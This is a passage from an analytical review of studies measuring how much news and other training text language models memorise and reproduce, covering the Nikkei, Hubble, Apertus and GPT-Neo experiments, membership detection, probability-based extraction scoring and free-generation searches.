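Carlini, Lee and colleagues had found that models reproduce more memorised text when given longer prefixes, and Ishihara and Takahashi report the same for Japanese, though their scores do not rise steadily with length. They sorted the test articles into five groups by the length of the free opening, and the 60-epoch model's average forward match, from the shortest group to the longest, was 0.89, 1.01, 0.73, 0.86 and 1.45 characters. The longest group scored highest, but its openings are 199 to 200 characters long, while those in the next group, which scored much lower, are 198 to 199. One extra character can hardly explain the gap. More likely, the groups contain different kinds of article, or a couple of long matches happened to fall in the last one. Five equal groups with these scores would also average 0.99 overall, not the 0.87 in the main results, which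 makes the breakdown less reliable still.

The detection experiment tested whether someone who has the model and an article, but not the training set, can tell whether the article was in that set. Ishihara and Takahashi used a method called Min-k% Prob, which averages the log-probabilities of the tokens in the article to which the model gave the lowest probabilities. The method assumes that a text from the training data contains fewer very unlikely tokens. They applied it to the 1,000 training articles and to the 1,000 articles from January 2023.

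The usual score for such a detector is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the detector scores a random article from the training data higher than a random article from outside it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. On the Nikkei models, the detector's AUC was about 0.6 at best. With 32 words of text, it did no better than chance. With 128 words and the 60-epoch model, it caught 27.6% of the training articles while wrongly flagging 10% of the others. Guessing would have caught 10%, but the detector is still too unreliable to show whether any single article was in the training data.

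The two groups also differ in date. A model trained on news up to 2021 will assign a lower probability to a report from 2023 partly because the world has changed, so some of the detector's small success may not come from memorisation.

The study's model, training and test limit how far its results carry over to other models. The model is about one-thirteenth the size of the largest GPT-2. It was trained for 60 epochs on a single newspaper, whereas LLaMA was trained on most of its tokens only once. The test generated one greedy continuation per article and scored only the first paywalled sentence. Few outsiders can repeat the work, because the corpus is sold by Nikkei and isn't freely available.

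### A larger model with Nikkei news added

A year later, the same two researchers took up the question of size in *Quantifying Memorization in Continual Pre-training with Japanese General or Industry-Specific Corpora* (Takahashi and Ishihara, 2025). They started from the chat version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and continued its training on Nikkei articles from 2010 to 2022, which came to about 700 million tokens without duplicates. Publishers and companies that want a specialised model often continue training an existing one because this needs far less computation than training from scratch. For comparison, the researchers trained a second copy on Japanese Wikipedia.

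The training used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Other researchers had found that models trained this way memorise relatively little, so training all the parameters might have given higher memorisation figures.

On 1,000 Nikkei articles, the longest forward match rose from 15 characters before the extra training to 27 after it, and the average rose from 1.00 to about 1.6. The published example of a long match is again the name of the COP26 conference.

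After the first 1,000 training steps, about a quarter of an epoch, the average had reached 1.49, and the remaining three and three-quarter epochs added only about 0.1. If the articles came in random order, the model had by then been trained on only about a quarter of them. Most of the gain must therefore have come from features the articles share, such as Nikkei's set phrases, and not from recall of the individual test articles.

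One example is a report on the European bond market. The prefix introduces the yield on German ten-year government bonds, and the article goes on to say that at 16:00 British time the yield stood at minus 0.179%, up 0.008 points from the same time the day before. The original Llama 3 wrote something different. After 1,000 training steps, the model exactly reproduced the time of day and the wording of the comparison with the day before, but reported a fall of 0.005 points to 0.335%. After four epochs, it reported a rise of 0.005 points to minus 0.343%, with the direction and minus sign correct but both figures still wrong.

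Takahashi and Ishihara interpret their results as showing that bigger models memorise more, since the 8-billion-parameter model overtook the small GPT-2 in similarity after a quarter of an epoch. But the comparison is loose, because the larger model's average forward match was already 1.00 before the additional Nikkei training, higher than the small model reached after 30 epochs on Nikkei alone. A better language model gets more characters right simply because it writes better Japanese. The increase during training is a safer measure, and it was real but small.

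Wikipedia articles gained less, from an average of 1.35 to about 1.55, probably because Llama 3 had already been trained on Wikipedia or similar text.

Detection improved slightly, with the best of five methods reaching an AUC of 0.689. A simple detector based only on the average probability of the text scored between 0.50 and 0.53 on Nikkei articles before the extra training, and up to 0.65 after it. Min-k% Prob, the method from the first study, scored below 0.5 on the same articles at every setting and length once training had begun. A publisher would need to check any of these tools on a model whose training data it knows before relying on it.

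### Inserting passages a set number of times

In the Nikkei experiments every article went through training equally often, so the researchers could compare models but not articles. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) varied how often passages appeared within a single training run. Hubble is a set of open models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, based on the Llama 3 design and trained on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of filtered web text. Each model has a standard version, trained on the web text alone, and a second version, trained on the same text with extra passages inserted. Each passage was randomly assigned to be inserted 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and those with 0 copies serve as control text.

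In an ordinary model, researchers can't easily tell whether a sentence was memorised because it occurred often or because it was easy to predict. Hubble avoids this problem by assigning the number of copies at random. Easy and hard passages are equally likely to get 256 copies, so a difference in memorisation between passages with different numbers of copies can be attributed to the copying.

The researchers also deleted 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the inserted material, so that the count for each passage would be accurate. They placed each insertion whole between two existing documents, with the usual markers around it. Together, the insertions, which also included biographies, chats and test questions, made up 0.08% of the smaller training set.

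Wei and colleagues used Wikipedia articles about recent events as a stand-in for news. They started from Wikipedia's pages for 2023 and 2024 and kept the about 1,500 articles written after the web text was collected. They took 1,000-character passages from these articles, and also inserted passages from popular and little-read books. The completion test prompted the model with part of a passage and checked whether its output exactly matched the text that followed.

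In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, this test showed no significant difference between Wikipedia passages with 4 copies and passages with none. Differences began to appear at 16 copies. However, the model already assigned a higher probability to the passages with 4 copies than to those with none. A few exposures make a text somewhat more likely, but not likely enough for the model to write it out. A news article that appeared once or a handful of times in the training data can therefore affect the model in a way that a prefix-completion test does not detect.

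Memorisation also depended on the amount of other training text and the size of the model. With the same inserted passages and five times as much other text, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised less at each number of copies. The 8-billion-parameter models needed fewer copies to memorise a passage than the 1-billion-parameter ones.

Memorisation also depended on when the passages appeared in training. In a set of 1-billion-parameter models, the researchers inserted the passages during only part of the training. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorised them. When they all came in the last quarter, it had memorised more than a model trained on them throughout. A book's popularity, which might have led to more discussion of it on the web, made almost no difference.

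If memorisation depends on a text's frequency relative to the rest of the corpus, the articles in the Nikkei study should have been easy to memorise. One copy among one or two billion tokens is as frequent as 50 to 100 copies among 100 billion, and the small GPT-2 was trained on the whole corpus up to 60 times. Yet it reproduced almost nothing verbatim. The most likely explanation is its limited capacity, since it had only 117 million parameters and every article in its corpus was repeated. The larger Hubble model had 8 billion parameters, and only a small fraction of its training text was repeated.

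Hubble also tests detection more cleanly. Wei and colleagues point out that earlier benchmarks compared older Wikipedia articles with newer ones, so a detector could succeed by picking up clues to the date. Hubble's random assignment removes that shortcut. For passages from little-read books in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, the simplest detector had an AUC of 0.54 for one copy, 0.56 for four, 0.73 for 16 and 0.996 for 64. The Nikkei study's 0.6 would fall between the values for 4 and 16 copies, though the models are too different for a close comparison.

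In another Hubble experiment, Wei and colleagues trained models on many paraphrased versions of invented biographies. The models could supply the personal details. When a biography had many versions, the 8-billion-parameter model was better at giving details from the name alone than a model trained on exact copies. The reverse happened with the basket-trading sentence, where the wording stayed and the fact was lost. So a model trained on many rewritten versions of an agency report can reproduce what the report said and still score poorly on a test of verbatim recall.

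Hubble's encyclopedia articles are an imperfect stand-in for news reports. They contain fewer quotations and stock phrases, and their copies are identical, while reprints of a news story often differ. The project also used about 200,000 hours of processor time, so other researchers insert test passages into saved versions of existing models instead of training new ones.

### Training that skips some tokens

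The third experiment tried to prevent memorisation. Apertus is a pair of open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters from a group of Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe training both on 15 trillion tokens with a variant of the Goldfish loss, a training rule that ignores some of the tokens. The rule comes from *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (2024), which tested it on a few texts repeated many times and under more normal training conditions.

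Ordinary training, as described earlier, raises the probability of every token that really came next. The Goldfish loss does this for only some of them:

L = −(1/|G|) ∑ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Gᵢ is 1 for a token that counts toward the loss and 0 for a token that the rule skips, and |G| is the number of tokens that count. The model still reads skipped tokens as context for later ones, but training never corrects its predictions of them. Apertus skips 2% of tokens.

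The training program must skip the same tokens in every copy of a text. Otherwise, a token skipped in one copy would count in another, and after enough repetitions the model would have learned the whole passage. The program therefore computes a number, called a hash, from the 50 tokens before each position and uses it to decide whether to skip the token there. The same 50 tokens always lead to the same decision, so identical copies of an article have the same gaps. When the model is later prompted to continue the article, it has to fill each gap from its general knowledge of the language. A stretch of 50 tokens has about a 64% chance of containing at least one gap, and a stretch of 500 tokens almost certainly has several. A wrong prediction at any gap can make the rest of the output diverge from the article.

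To test the rule, Hernández-Cano and colleagues inserted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of old books, into the training data between 1 and 128 times. They then gave the finished base models prefixes of 50 to 5,000 tokens and scored the next 500 tokens with ROUGE-L.

Both models stayed at a ROUGE-L of about 0.18, the same as for Gutenberg passages that had not been inserted. For the 70-billion-parameter model, with 500-token prefixes and greedy decoding, the score was 0.178 with no copies, 0.184 with one and 0.188 with 128. A ROUGE-L of 0.18 on a 500-token passage corresponds to about 90 tokens in the same order, which any two pieces of English prose will share through common words and punctuation. The longest unbroken match averaged 5 to 7 tokens.

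Apertus often fell into repetitive loops under greedy decoding, which could also explain its low scores, since a looping model scores badly whatever it has memorised. The researchers therefore repeated the test with nucleus sampling, which draws from the most probable tokens up to a combined probability of 90%. The variety of words in the output then came close to that of the real books, but ROUGE-L remained at 0.175 to 0.180.

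The Apertus tests didn't include a model trained on the same data without the Goldfish loss, so they alone can't show how much the loss contributed. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) makes this comparison on a smaller scale, using 50-token prefixes and 500-token continuations, also from books. After 128 exposures, a normally trained 8-billion-parameter model had a ROUGE-L above 0.95 on most passages, while models trained with the Goldfish loss never exceeded 0.4. This is strong evidence that the Goldfish loss limits memorisation of text that recurs in exactly the same form.

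The rule is weakest on text that recurs in slightly different forms, as news often does. Of 10,672 Gutenberg passages, 22 had a ROUGE-L of 0.7 or more. All were famous texts, including Shakespeare's plays, poems by Keats, the Bible and the US Constitution, which also occur many times elsewhere in the training data with different line breaks or spacing. Changing a single token alters the hash for the next 50 positions, so the gaps fall in new places and the model can learn from one copy the tokens it could not learn from another.

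An agency report that fifty newspapers have each trimmed and reformatted exists in many slightly different copies, as a Shakespeare speech does. The Apertus tests included no news, so it is unknown how often the protection fails for articles. It is probably best for a newspaper's own exclusive reporting and worst for wire copy. The Apertus training data also excluded every website that had blocked the common AI crawlers by January 2025, including older copies of those sites. Articles from newspapers that had opted out would be in the training data only if another site had reprinted them.

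Results from Apertus and Hubble differ on how the timing of insertion affects recall. Among the 5% of Apertus passages with the strongest recall, those inserted in the first 9 trillion tokens of training scored higher than those inserted in the next 3 trillion, whereas Hubble's recall of early passages faded. Hernández-Cano and colleagues caution that the two sets of Apertus passages may have differed in difficulty.

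They also found high scores on tables, recipe lists and contents pages, which they attribute to learned templates instead of memorised text. In most of these passages, no more than 40% of the tokens were distinct. Checking for this would catch a league table or a list of share prices, but would probably miss the basket-trading sentence, which is ordinary varied prose with one number to fill in.

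## Prompting open models with their own training text

Researchers trained most of the models in the previous section specially for the experiment. More often, a tester takes an existing model, picks passages that were, or probably were, in its training data, and prompts the model to complete them. This allows tests on much larger models, but the tester cannot control how often a passage occurred in training, and for some models can only guess whether it occurred at all.

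### Size, copies and prefix length in GPT-Neo

The standard study of this kind is the 2022 paper by Carlini and colleagues. It mainly studies GPT-Neo, a name it uses for four models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile. To over-represent repeated text in one sample, the researchers drew 1,000 passages from each band of copy counts between 6–8 and 724–861, at passage lengths of up to 500 tokens. The model received all but the last 50 tokens of each passage and continued the text by greedy decoding, with those 50 tokens as the reference.

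The share of references that the models reproduced exactly rose with model size, the number of copies and the length of the prefix. All three relations were log-linear, so each doubling of model size, for example, added about the same number of percentage points.

A tenfold increase in parameters added 19 percentage points. The largest GPT-Neo has 48 times as many parameters as the smallest, which implies a difference of about 32 points at this rate. The 6-billion-parameter model reproduced 33% of the references after 50 tokens of prefix and 65% after 450, a gain of roughly ten points for each doubling of the prefix. The models rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times in the training data, but with 150 tokens of prefix the 2.7-billion-parameter model reproduced 53.6% of passages that had 100 copies.

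A larger model is also better at predicting text in general, so some of the gain from size might not come from memorisation. To check this, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which were trained on different data. The GPT-2 model closest in size to the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for GPT-Neo, and GPT-2's score did not rise with model size. The passages GPT-2 completed were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases.

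In one example of the size effect, the prompt is a list of quotations that breaks off partway through a saying, credited to William James, about how people receive new ideas. The 6-billion-parameter model finishes the saying, credits James and continues correctly into the next quotation. The next smaller model gets the middle of the saying right, but invents the ending and credits George Bernard Shaw. The 1.3-billion-parameter model invents a different saying and credits it to Thomas Paine, and the smallest repeats a phrase about a man of principle until it runs out of tokens. For news, the two middle results are the worrying ones, because a reader who does not know the original cannot tell where the real quotation stops.

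Rates were much lower in a random sample of the Pile. The 6-billion-parameter model reproduced the last 50 tokens of 7% of the 1,000-token passages, compared with 4% for the smallest GPT-Neo and about 2% for the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. After allowing for the passages GPT-2 could complete, the researchers concluded that the largest model had memorised at least 1% of the Pile.

These relations hold less well between model families than within one. The OPT models were trained on data that overlaps with the Pile and was deduplicated, meaning that repeated text was removed. The 66-billion-parameter OPT model memorised a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo, which is about 500 times smaller. Either deduplication reduced memorisation, or a modest change in the mix of training text changes what a model retains. The researchers could not tell which without OPT's training set. A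 tester therefore cannot infer the recall of a 7B LLaMA model from that of a 6B GPT-Neo.

The number of copies does not perfectly predict memorisation either. T5, a model family trained to fill in missing text, did better on passages with 138 to 158 copies than on those with 159 to 196, because the first group was mainly blank space.

### Agency copy and articles published once

These results suggest that a model is more likely to memorise an agency report carried by a hundred sites than an article that only one newspaper published. GPT-Neo 2.7B could complete more than half of the passages with a hundred copies, whereas Carlini and colleagues say that text occurring once is rarely memorised, at least by models of this size. The Hubble experiment, which set the number of copies at random, supports this, since recall in one of its models only became measurable at 16 copies.

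The comparison needs some care, because the hundred copies in GPT-Neo's training data were identical, while reprints of an agency report seldom are. A model may therefore recite a different version from the one the tester holds. A second measurement in the 2022 paper suggests how much memorisation a test can miss this way. For passages with 100 copies, 15.8% of the continuations matched the expected reference, but 32.6% matched some text in the training set. The published rates leave out these additional matches because searching the whole set took too much computation to do routinely.

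Developers now usually remove duplicates before training, but this only partly reduces the gap between agency copy and exclusive reporting. Carlini and colleagues compared 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on C4 with and without deduplication. Of the passages that originally occurred fewer than 35 times, the model trained with repeated 50-token strings removed reproduced 1.2%, compared with 3.6% for the model trained without deduplication. For passages with more than about 100 copies, deduplication made no difference. The researchers attribute this to near-duplicates, some of which any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes will miss. A widely reprinted agency report, trimmed a little differently on every site, is the sort of text such a method would miss.

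A newspaper's own reporting can also be copied many times. *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs* found that frequently republished articles, including some from the New York Times, were much more likely to be memorised than arbitrary ones. Memorisation depends on how many times the wording appeared in the training text, which the byline does not reliably indicate.

### Tests with news openings

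Few published tests prompt an ordinary open model with the opening of a news article, and there seem to be none for LLaMA 7B or OpenLLaMA 7B. For GPT-2, the evidence on English news comes mostly from freely generated text. In 2020, Carlini and colleagues found that this text included lists of headlines from the American news site The Hill, complete with the site's layout. *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (2024) tests models on CNN articles, but only after training them further on those articles, so the results are weak evidence of what the models had learned originally.

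Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) ran the closest matching test in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, which examines what a model loses if its developer leaves websites that block AI crawlers out of the training data. They prompted several models with the first 128, 256 or 512 tokens of 12,800 New York Times articles from FineWeb-Edu, a large web collection. Some were existing open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.2. Others were 1.5-billion-parameter models that the researchers trained on 100 billion tokens, with or without the blocked sites. The prompts began at the first word of each article, where recall should be easiest to find, since Hernández-Cano and colleagues cite earlier work in which the first tokens a model reads triggered the strongest recall.

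The table gives the averages for 256-token prefixes. The longest common substring is presumably measured in characters, as in the study whose set-up Fan and colleagues followed. BLEU is on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Longest common substring | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 | 19.5 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 | 24.4 | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 | 27.1 | 1.54 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 31.0 | 1.95 |
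| Llama 3.2 | 1.2 | 20.7 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 22.8 | 0.70 |
| Own model, all sites | 1.5 | 23.1 | 0.63 |
| Own model, blocked sites left out | 1.5 | 21.3 | 0.51 |
| Own model, news publishers left out too | 1.5 | 21.1 | 0.55 |

Thirty-one characters is five or six English words, so on average the 7B model wrote its own article and shared a short phrase with the real one. Its BLEU score is far below 75, the usual cut-off for a near-verbatim copy when converted to this scale. GPT-4 shared about as much text, 29 characters, with New York Times articles published after its training, but that was a separate test and its continuations may have had a different length.

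The researchers' own models are a useful comparison because they differ only in their training text. Leaving out the blocked sites and a list of 1,158 news publishers shortened the longest match from 23.1 characters to 21.1, so a model reaches most of the score without training on those publishers. The control is not quite clean, however. Removing the blocked sites cut the share of documents that had a 50-token string in common with a New York Times article by only a quarter, from 0.354% to 0.267%. Much of the remaining overlap was in articles that other sites had republished.

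Fan and colleagues interpret the rise from 19.5 to 31.0 across the Qwen models as growing memorisation. Memorisation may explain part of the rise, but larger models are also better at guessing ordinary newspaper phrasing, and nobody outside Alibaba knows which of the articles were in Qwen's training data. The averages also don't show whether the models reproduced long passages from a few of the 12,800 articles.

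### Scoring by probability

In all of these tests, the model produces one continuation by greedy decoding, and the tester compares it with the reference. Hayes and colleagues propose skipping the generation step. The tester feeds the model the prefix followed by the reference and reads off the probability that the model gave each token of the reference. The product of these probabilities, p, is the chance that the model would generate the whole reference.

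This calculation takes a single pass through the model, about as much work as a greedy test, and gives a probability, p, instead of a yes or no. The formula for repeated tries given earlier, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, then gives the chance of seeing the passage at least once in n tries. Hayes and colleagues checked the calculation on 250 Wikipedia passages by having Pythia 6.9B write 1,000 continuations of each, and the observed frequencies agreed with the predicted ones.

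The probabilities multiply, so small differences per token become very large over 50 tokens. For simplicity, the table uses the same probability for every correct token.

| Probability of each correct token | Chance of the full 50 tokens in one try | Tries for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 0.077 | 38 |
| 0.90 | 0.005 | about 580 |
| 0.80 | 0.000014 | about 210,000 |

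A model that gives each correct token in a long passage a 90% chance has learned a good deal about the passage, but someone who samples a few continuations will almost certainly see errors and conclude that it has not. Greedy decoding would reproduce the passage exactly, because a token with a 90% chance is always the most probable one.

The greedy test can therefore overstate what an ordinary user would see. It can also miss passages like the Pythia 12B example, in which one correct token ranked second. Hayes and colleagues measured both effects on 10,000 Enron emails, which are part of the Pile. Greedy decoding recovered 1.3% of the passages from Pythia 2.8B. With top-k sampling, it took about 17 tries per passage before 1.3% of passages had at least an even chance of appearing. With unlimited tries, that share rose to 9.04%, about seven times the greedy rate. For Pythia 12B, the greedy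 rate was 3.07% and the share with unlimited tries was 16.07%.

The scoring method can reverse a comparison between models. Pythia 1B had a higher rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B with greedy decoding, but GPT-Neo 1.3B had the higher rate at every number of tries when scored by probability.

A model will write almost anything given enough tries, so a very low probability of producing a text does not show that it memorised the text. The researchers checked for such false positives with emails that were not in the training data, and the extraction rate stayed at practically zero up to 50,000 tries. Cooper and colleagues set their minimum probability at one in a thousand, which is still strict. To reach it, the 50 correct tokens must have an average probability (geometric mean) of about 0.87, and no more than 9 of them can differ from the model's first choice.

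Cooper and colleagues also added up the probabilities of all the near-verbatim versions they could find, since a copy with one altered comma is still a copy. For a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, LLaMA 13B had a 14% chance of writing the exact text and at least a 72% chance of writing it within five edits. With this method, they found that 2.57% of the Wikipedia passages in OLMo 2 32B's training data were extractable, about four times the rate of exact greedy matches reported earlier.

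Their results for *Gatsby* are also the best available indication of how a 7B model of the LLaMA type compares with a larger one on a text both were trained on. Llama 2 7B yielded 240 extractable passages, the 13B version 535 and the 70B version 4,324, or about 2%, 5% and 39% of the passages tested. The 70B model has ten times as many parameters as the 7B model and yielded eighteen times as many passages. The novel must occur in many copies online, so a 7B model would presumably recall much less of an article from a local newspaper.

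### Developers' checks in 2026

Several teams now test their own models for memorisation before release. Two such checks from 2026 are informative because the researchers examined the highest-scoring cases individually.

In *Fine PT-PT Web*, Vinagre, Guerra and colleagues (2026) built a 41-billion-token collection from the Portuguese Web Archive, with 41% of the text from media sites and nearly 44% from blogs. The training data for AMALIA, a 9-billion-parameter model for European Portuguese, included an early version of this collection. AMALIA's developers made it by further training the multilingual model EuroLLM 9B. To test AMALIA, the researchers sampled 1,000 documents, cut each to at most 4,096 tokens and split it in half. AMALIA continued the first half by greedy decoding, and the researchers counted how many words from the start of its output matched the original second half.

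For about 99% of the documents, the match was six words or fewer, and the average was 0.70 words. EuroLLM, which had not had the extra training, also averaged 0.70. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.62, and OLMo 2 7B, a model trained on English, averaged 0.45. Training on the collection did not increase memorisation by this measure.

The longest matches have little to do with recalling a particular document:

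- AMALIA's longest, at 26 words, is the clinical definition of high blood pressure, with its thresholds of 140 and 90 mmHg. The model then goes on to call the condition a silent disease, while the real page asks why blood pressure matters. EuroLLM's longest match is also 26 words.
- An 18-word match is a notice on a legal website about documents available as PDF or DOC files.
- An 11-word match repeats a quotation that already stands at the start of the article, and therefore in the prefix.

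The last of these comes from an article about the Portuguese language. The person quoted complains that schools teach writing badly and do not teach speaking at all, and in the original goes on to say that families are left to teach speech. After the real complaint, AMALIA instead continues the quotation with an invented remark about language being a living organism. This attributes made-up words to the person quoted, which is the kind of error a news reader has most reason to fear.

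Since a forward match misses copying that begins a few words later, the researchers also calculated BLEU scores, which range from 0 to 1. AMALIA averaged 0.03, and its highest score was 0.33, well below 0.75. Deduplication probably helped. Removing near-duplicates within each of the archive's collections cut 731 million documents to 148 million, and further filtering and a second round of deduplication across collections left 24.6 million.

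Bergmanis and colleagues used a looser measure to test TildeOpen, their 30-billion-parameter model for European languages. They took 965 documents from the last slice of the training data, which the model should recall best, and again used the first half of each as the prefix. They scored the continuations with ChrF++, a translation measure that counts shared runs of characters and words, then flagged every document that scored above 45 out of 100 and read the flagged documents.

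That caught 51 documents, or about 5%. Of these, 23 were parallel texts (the same content in two languages), 13 were computer code and 6 were mathematics. All three kinds are predictable by nature, and in a parallel text the prefix may already contain a translation of the reference. The other nine were ordinary prose. Those in four of the languages were short texts of around 75 words that scored well because the model had stayed on the topic. In the English and French ones, the model had copied page headers word for word and then written about something else.

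The Estonian document was a long medical instruction text that appeared in the training data three times in Estonian, twice more in the parallel texts, and again in translation in other languages. This is the only case that resembles real recall, and the repetition explains it. The developers had limited training to an average of two and a half passes over each document, but their deduplication worked within a language, so it missed a text that came in through several collections. It could miss a press release issued in ten languages in the same way.

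Boilerplate appears in other developers' data too. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) prompted the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 with the first 25 tokens of documents from its training data and found many for which the model reproduced the next 25 tokens exactly. Software licences and advertising lines stood out among them. A test on complete web pages will include such text unless the tester removes it first, and news pages have plenty of it, such as subscription offers, cookie notices and agency copyright lines.

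### GPT-2 XL and Pythia with attention heads removed

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, studied which parts of GPT-2 and Pythia, two older model families, produce recitation. To find passages that the largest GPT-2 could recite, they ran the completion test on every sequence in OpenWebText, an open collection that stands in for GPT-2's unpublished training set. They found 4,800 memorised passages using 50 tokens of prefix and 50 of reference, and 5,590 using 16 of each. These are very small numbers for a collection of tens of gigabytes. For Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B, they drew 20,000 passages for each model from a public list of sequences that the models were already known to recite.

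They then switched off some of the attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens the model uses to predict the next. They used a short optimisation run to pick heads that could be removed without making the model worse at predicting Wikipedia text. In GPT-2, it picked 729 of the 1,200 heads. Without them, the model recited 315 of the 5,590 short passages and 1,103 of the 4,800 longer ones, and its predictions on the Wikipedia benchmark improved slightly. The number of passages recited by the Pythia models fell from 20,000 to between about 2,900 and 4,800, depending on the model and the passage length.

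Removing the same number of heads at random suppressed recitation about as well, but it ruined the models, and a model that can no longer write sentences will not recite them either. (The paper gives identical counts for random removal of 729 heads and of 558, so one of the two sets is probably a mistake.)

The model may still retain the text despite this reduction. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro measured the gap between the model's scores for its first and second choice of token, which converts to odds because the scores are logarithmic. On memorised passages, GPT-2's first choice was typically about 2,200 times as likely as the second, compared with 7.5 times on other text. After pruning, the figure for memorised passages was still about 47. That drop is enough to break an exact greedy match somewhere in most passages, but the ratio remains well above that for ordinary text. The researchers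 warn that sampling or longer prompts might still recover the passages, and scoring by probability would be the natural way to find out.

### Why average rates are low while some texts come back at length

The extreme odds on memorised text help explain how the average match in the Portuguese test can be under one word even though a model can recite a whole book.

Most passages in a training set occur once or a few times, while a small number occur hundreds or thousands of times, so a random sample consists almost entirely of text that a model is unlikely to retain. Carlini and colleagues warned that even 50,000 random passages from the Pile would probably contain too few heavily repeated ones to measure. Additional learning also has an uneven effect on how often a model reproduces a passage. If the probability of each correct token rises from 0.80 to 0.90, a 50-token passage is still very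 unlikely to appear in a few sampled continuations. A further rise to 0.99 increases the chance of reproducing it from about one try in 200 to three in five.

Recitation also sustains itself, because each correct token becomes part of the prefix for the next one, and a longer true prefix makes recall more likely. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99, a 500-token continuation succeeds in fewer than one try in a hundred. At 0.999, it succeeds in about 60%. A model that keeps its probabilities that high can recite a text for pages, as Llama 3.1 70B did with the first Harry Potter book. Lemley and Cooper see memorisation as the only reasonable explanation for that result. The researchers had not expected this much memorisation. According to *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, some books were about ten times as heavily memorised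 in the newer Llama models as their worst-case estimates had allowed.

A model reciting a news report can go wrong at more points than one reciting a novel, because news reports are full of dates, prices and casualty figures that are hard to predict from the preceding words. In the Nikkei study, the recitation of the basket-trading sentence went wrong at a figure of this kind.

Small tests can easily miss the rare text that a model does recite. If a test on 1,000 random documents finds no long recitation, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, by the same calculation used for repeated tries. In a collection of 24.6 million documents, that would be about 74,000 documents. A publisher who wants to know whether a model can recite any of its articles will learn more by testing the ones that other sites reprinted most often, but the result should not be reported as the rate for the whole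 newspaper.

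## Letting models write freely and searching for copies

Some researchers give a model a few random words, or none at all, and search its output for passages of known text. This can find copied text that nobody thought to look for, whereas a prefix-completion test only covers articles the tester already has. Searching free output also measures how often a model recites when the prompt contains no article, which a prefix-completion test does not.

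### GPT-2's 600,000 samples

In their 2020 study, Carlini and colleagues had the largest GPT-2 write 600,000 samples of 256 tokens, roughly 200 words each. A third of the samples began with only the marker that opens a document. Another third began the same way, but the sampling was close to random for the first 20 tokens, which made the openings more varied. For the rest, the model continued snippets of five to ten tokens from web pages.

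The researchers could not read all of this, so they ranked the samples by how likely each was to be memorised. The obvious measure is perplexity,

exp(−(1/n) ∑ log f(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

where n is the number of tokens and f is the model's probability for each, as before. A perplexity of 1 means that the model was certain of every token, and a perplexity of 2 means that it was on average as unsure as with the toss of a coin. Low perplexity alone turned out to be a poor guide. Of the 100 samples checked under this ranking from the batch that began with only the marker, 9 were memorised. Most false alarms in such a ranking were a single phrase, such as "I love you", repeated over and over.

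Any model can predict text like that, so the researchers looked for samples that GPT-2 predicted well and another predictor did not. The other predictors were the two smaller GPT-2 models, which can store less, and zlib, a file-compression program. zlib compresses repetitive text well but unusual names and numbers poorly. If a sample compresses poorly but has a low perplexity, GPT-2 has probably stored it. Another ranking compared a sample's perplexity with that of the same text in lower case, which picks out text with unusual capitals. The best combination was zlib with the web snippets, where 67 of 100 samples were memorised.

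The researchers ranked each of three batches of samples in six ways and took 100 samples from each ranking, which gave 1,800 to check. Four of them searched the web for exact matches, and OpenAI then compared the samples with GPT-2's unpublished training data. This confirmed that 604 samples, about a third, appeared in the training data. The table shows what these contained, leaving out five categories with 15 samples or fewer. A sample can belong to several categories.

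| Type of content | Samples |
|---|---|
| US and international news | 109 |
| Log files and error reports | 79 |
| Licences, terms of use, copyright notices | 54 |
| Lists of named items (games, countries) | 54 |
| Forum or wiki entries | 53 |
| Working web addresses | 50 |
| Named individuals, outside news | 46 |
| Promotional text | 45 |
| Random-looking strings | 35 |
| Contact details | 32 |
| Computer code | 31 |
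| Configuration files | 30 |
| Religious texts | 25 |
| Donald Trump's tweets and quotations | 12 |
| Technology news | 11 |
| Sports news | 9 |

News, the largest category, includes headlines as well as articles, and many of the samples came from one site, The Hill. Nearly all of these were lists of headlines separated by vertical bars. They began with two words run together, as in "TrumpJesuit", and contained "ADVERTISEMENT" and "MORE". Carlini and colleagues found web pages with the same lists in the same layout. They suspect that the oddities helped GPT-2 memorise the lists, since "TrumpJesuit" occurs nowhere else on the web.

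The rankings also favoured this kind of text. Comparison with zlib found 40 news samples and comparison with lower case found 39, while comparison with the smallest GPT-2, which tends to find rarer text, found 9. The 109 samples are therefore good evidence that GPT-2 had stored widely repeated headline lists, but much weaker evidence that it had stored reporters' articles.

Nor did the model need a news-like prompt. The paper's breakdown attributes 88 news samples to the batch that began with only the marker, 31 to the batch with varied openings and 7 to the web snippets. (These add up to 126, not 109, so they are only a rough guide.)

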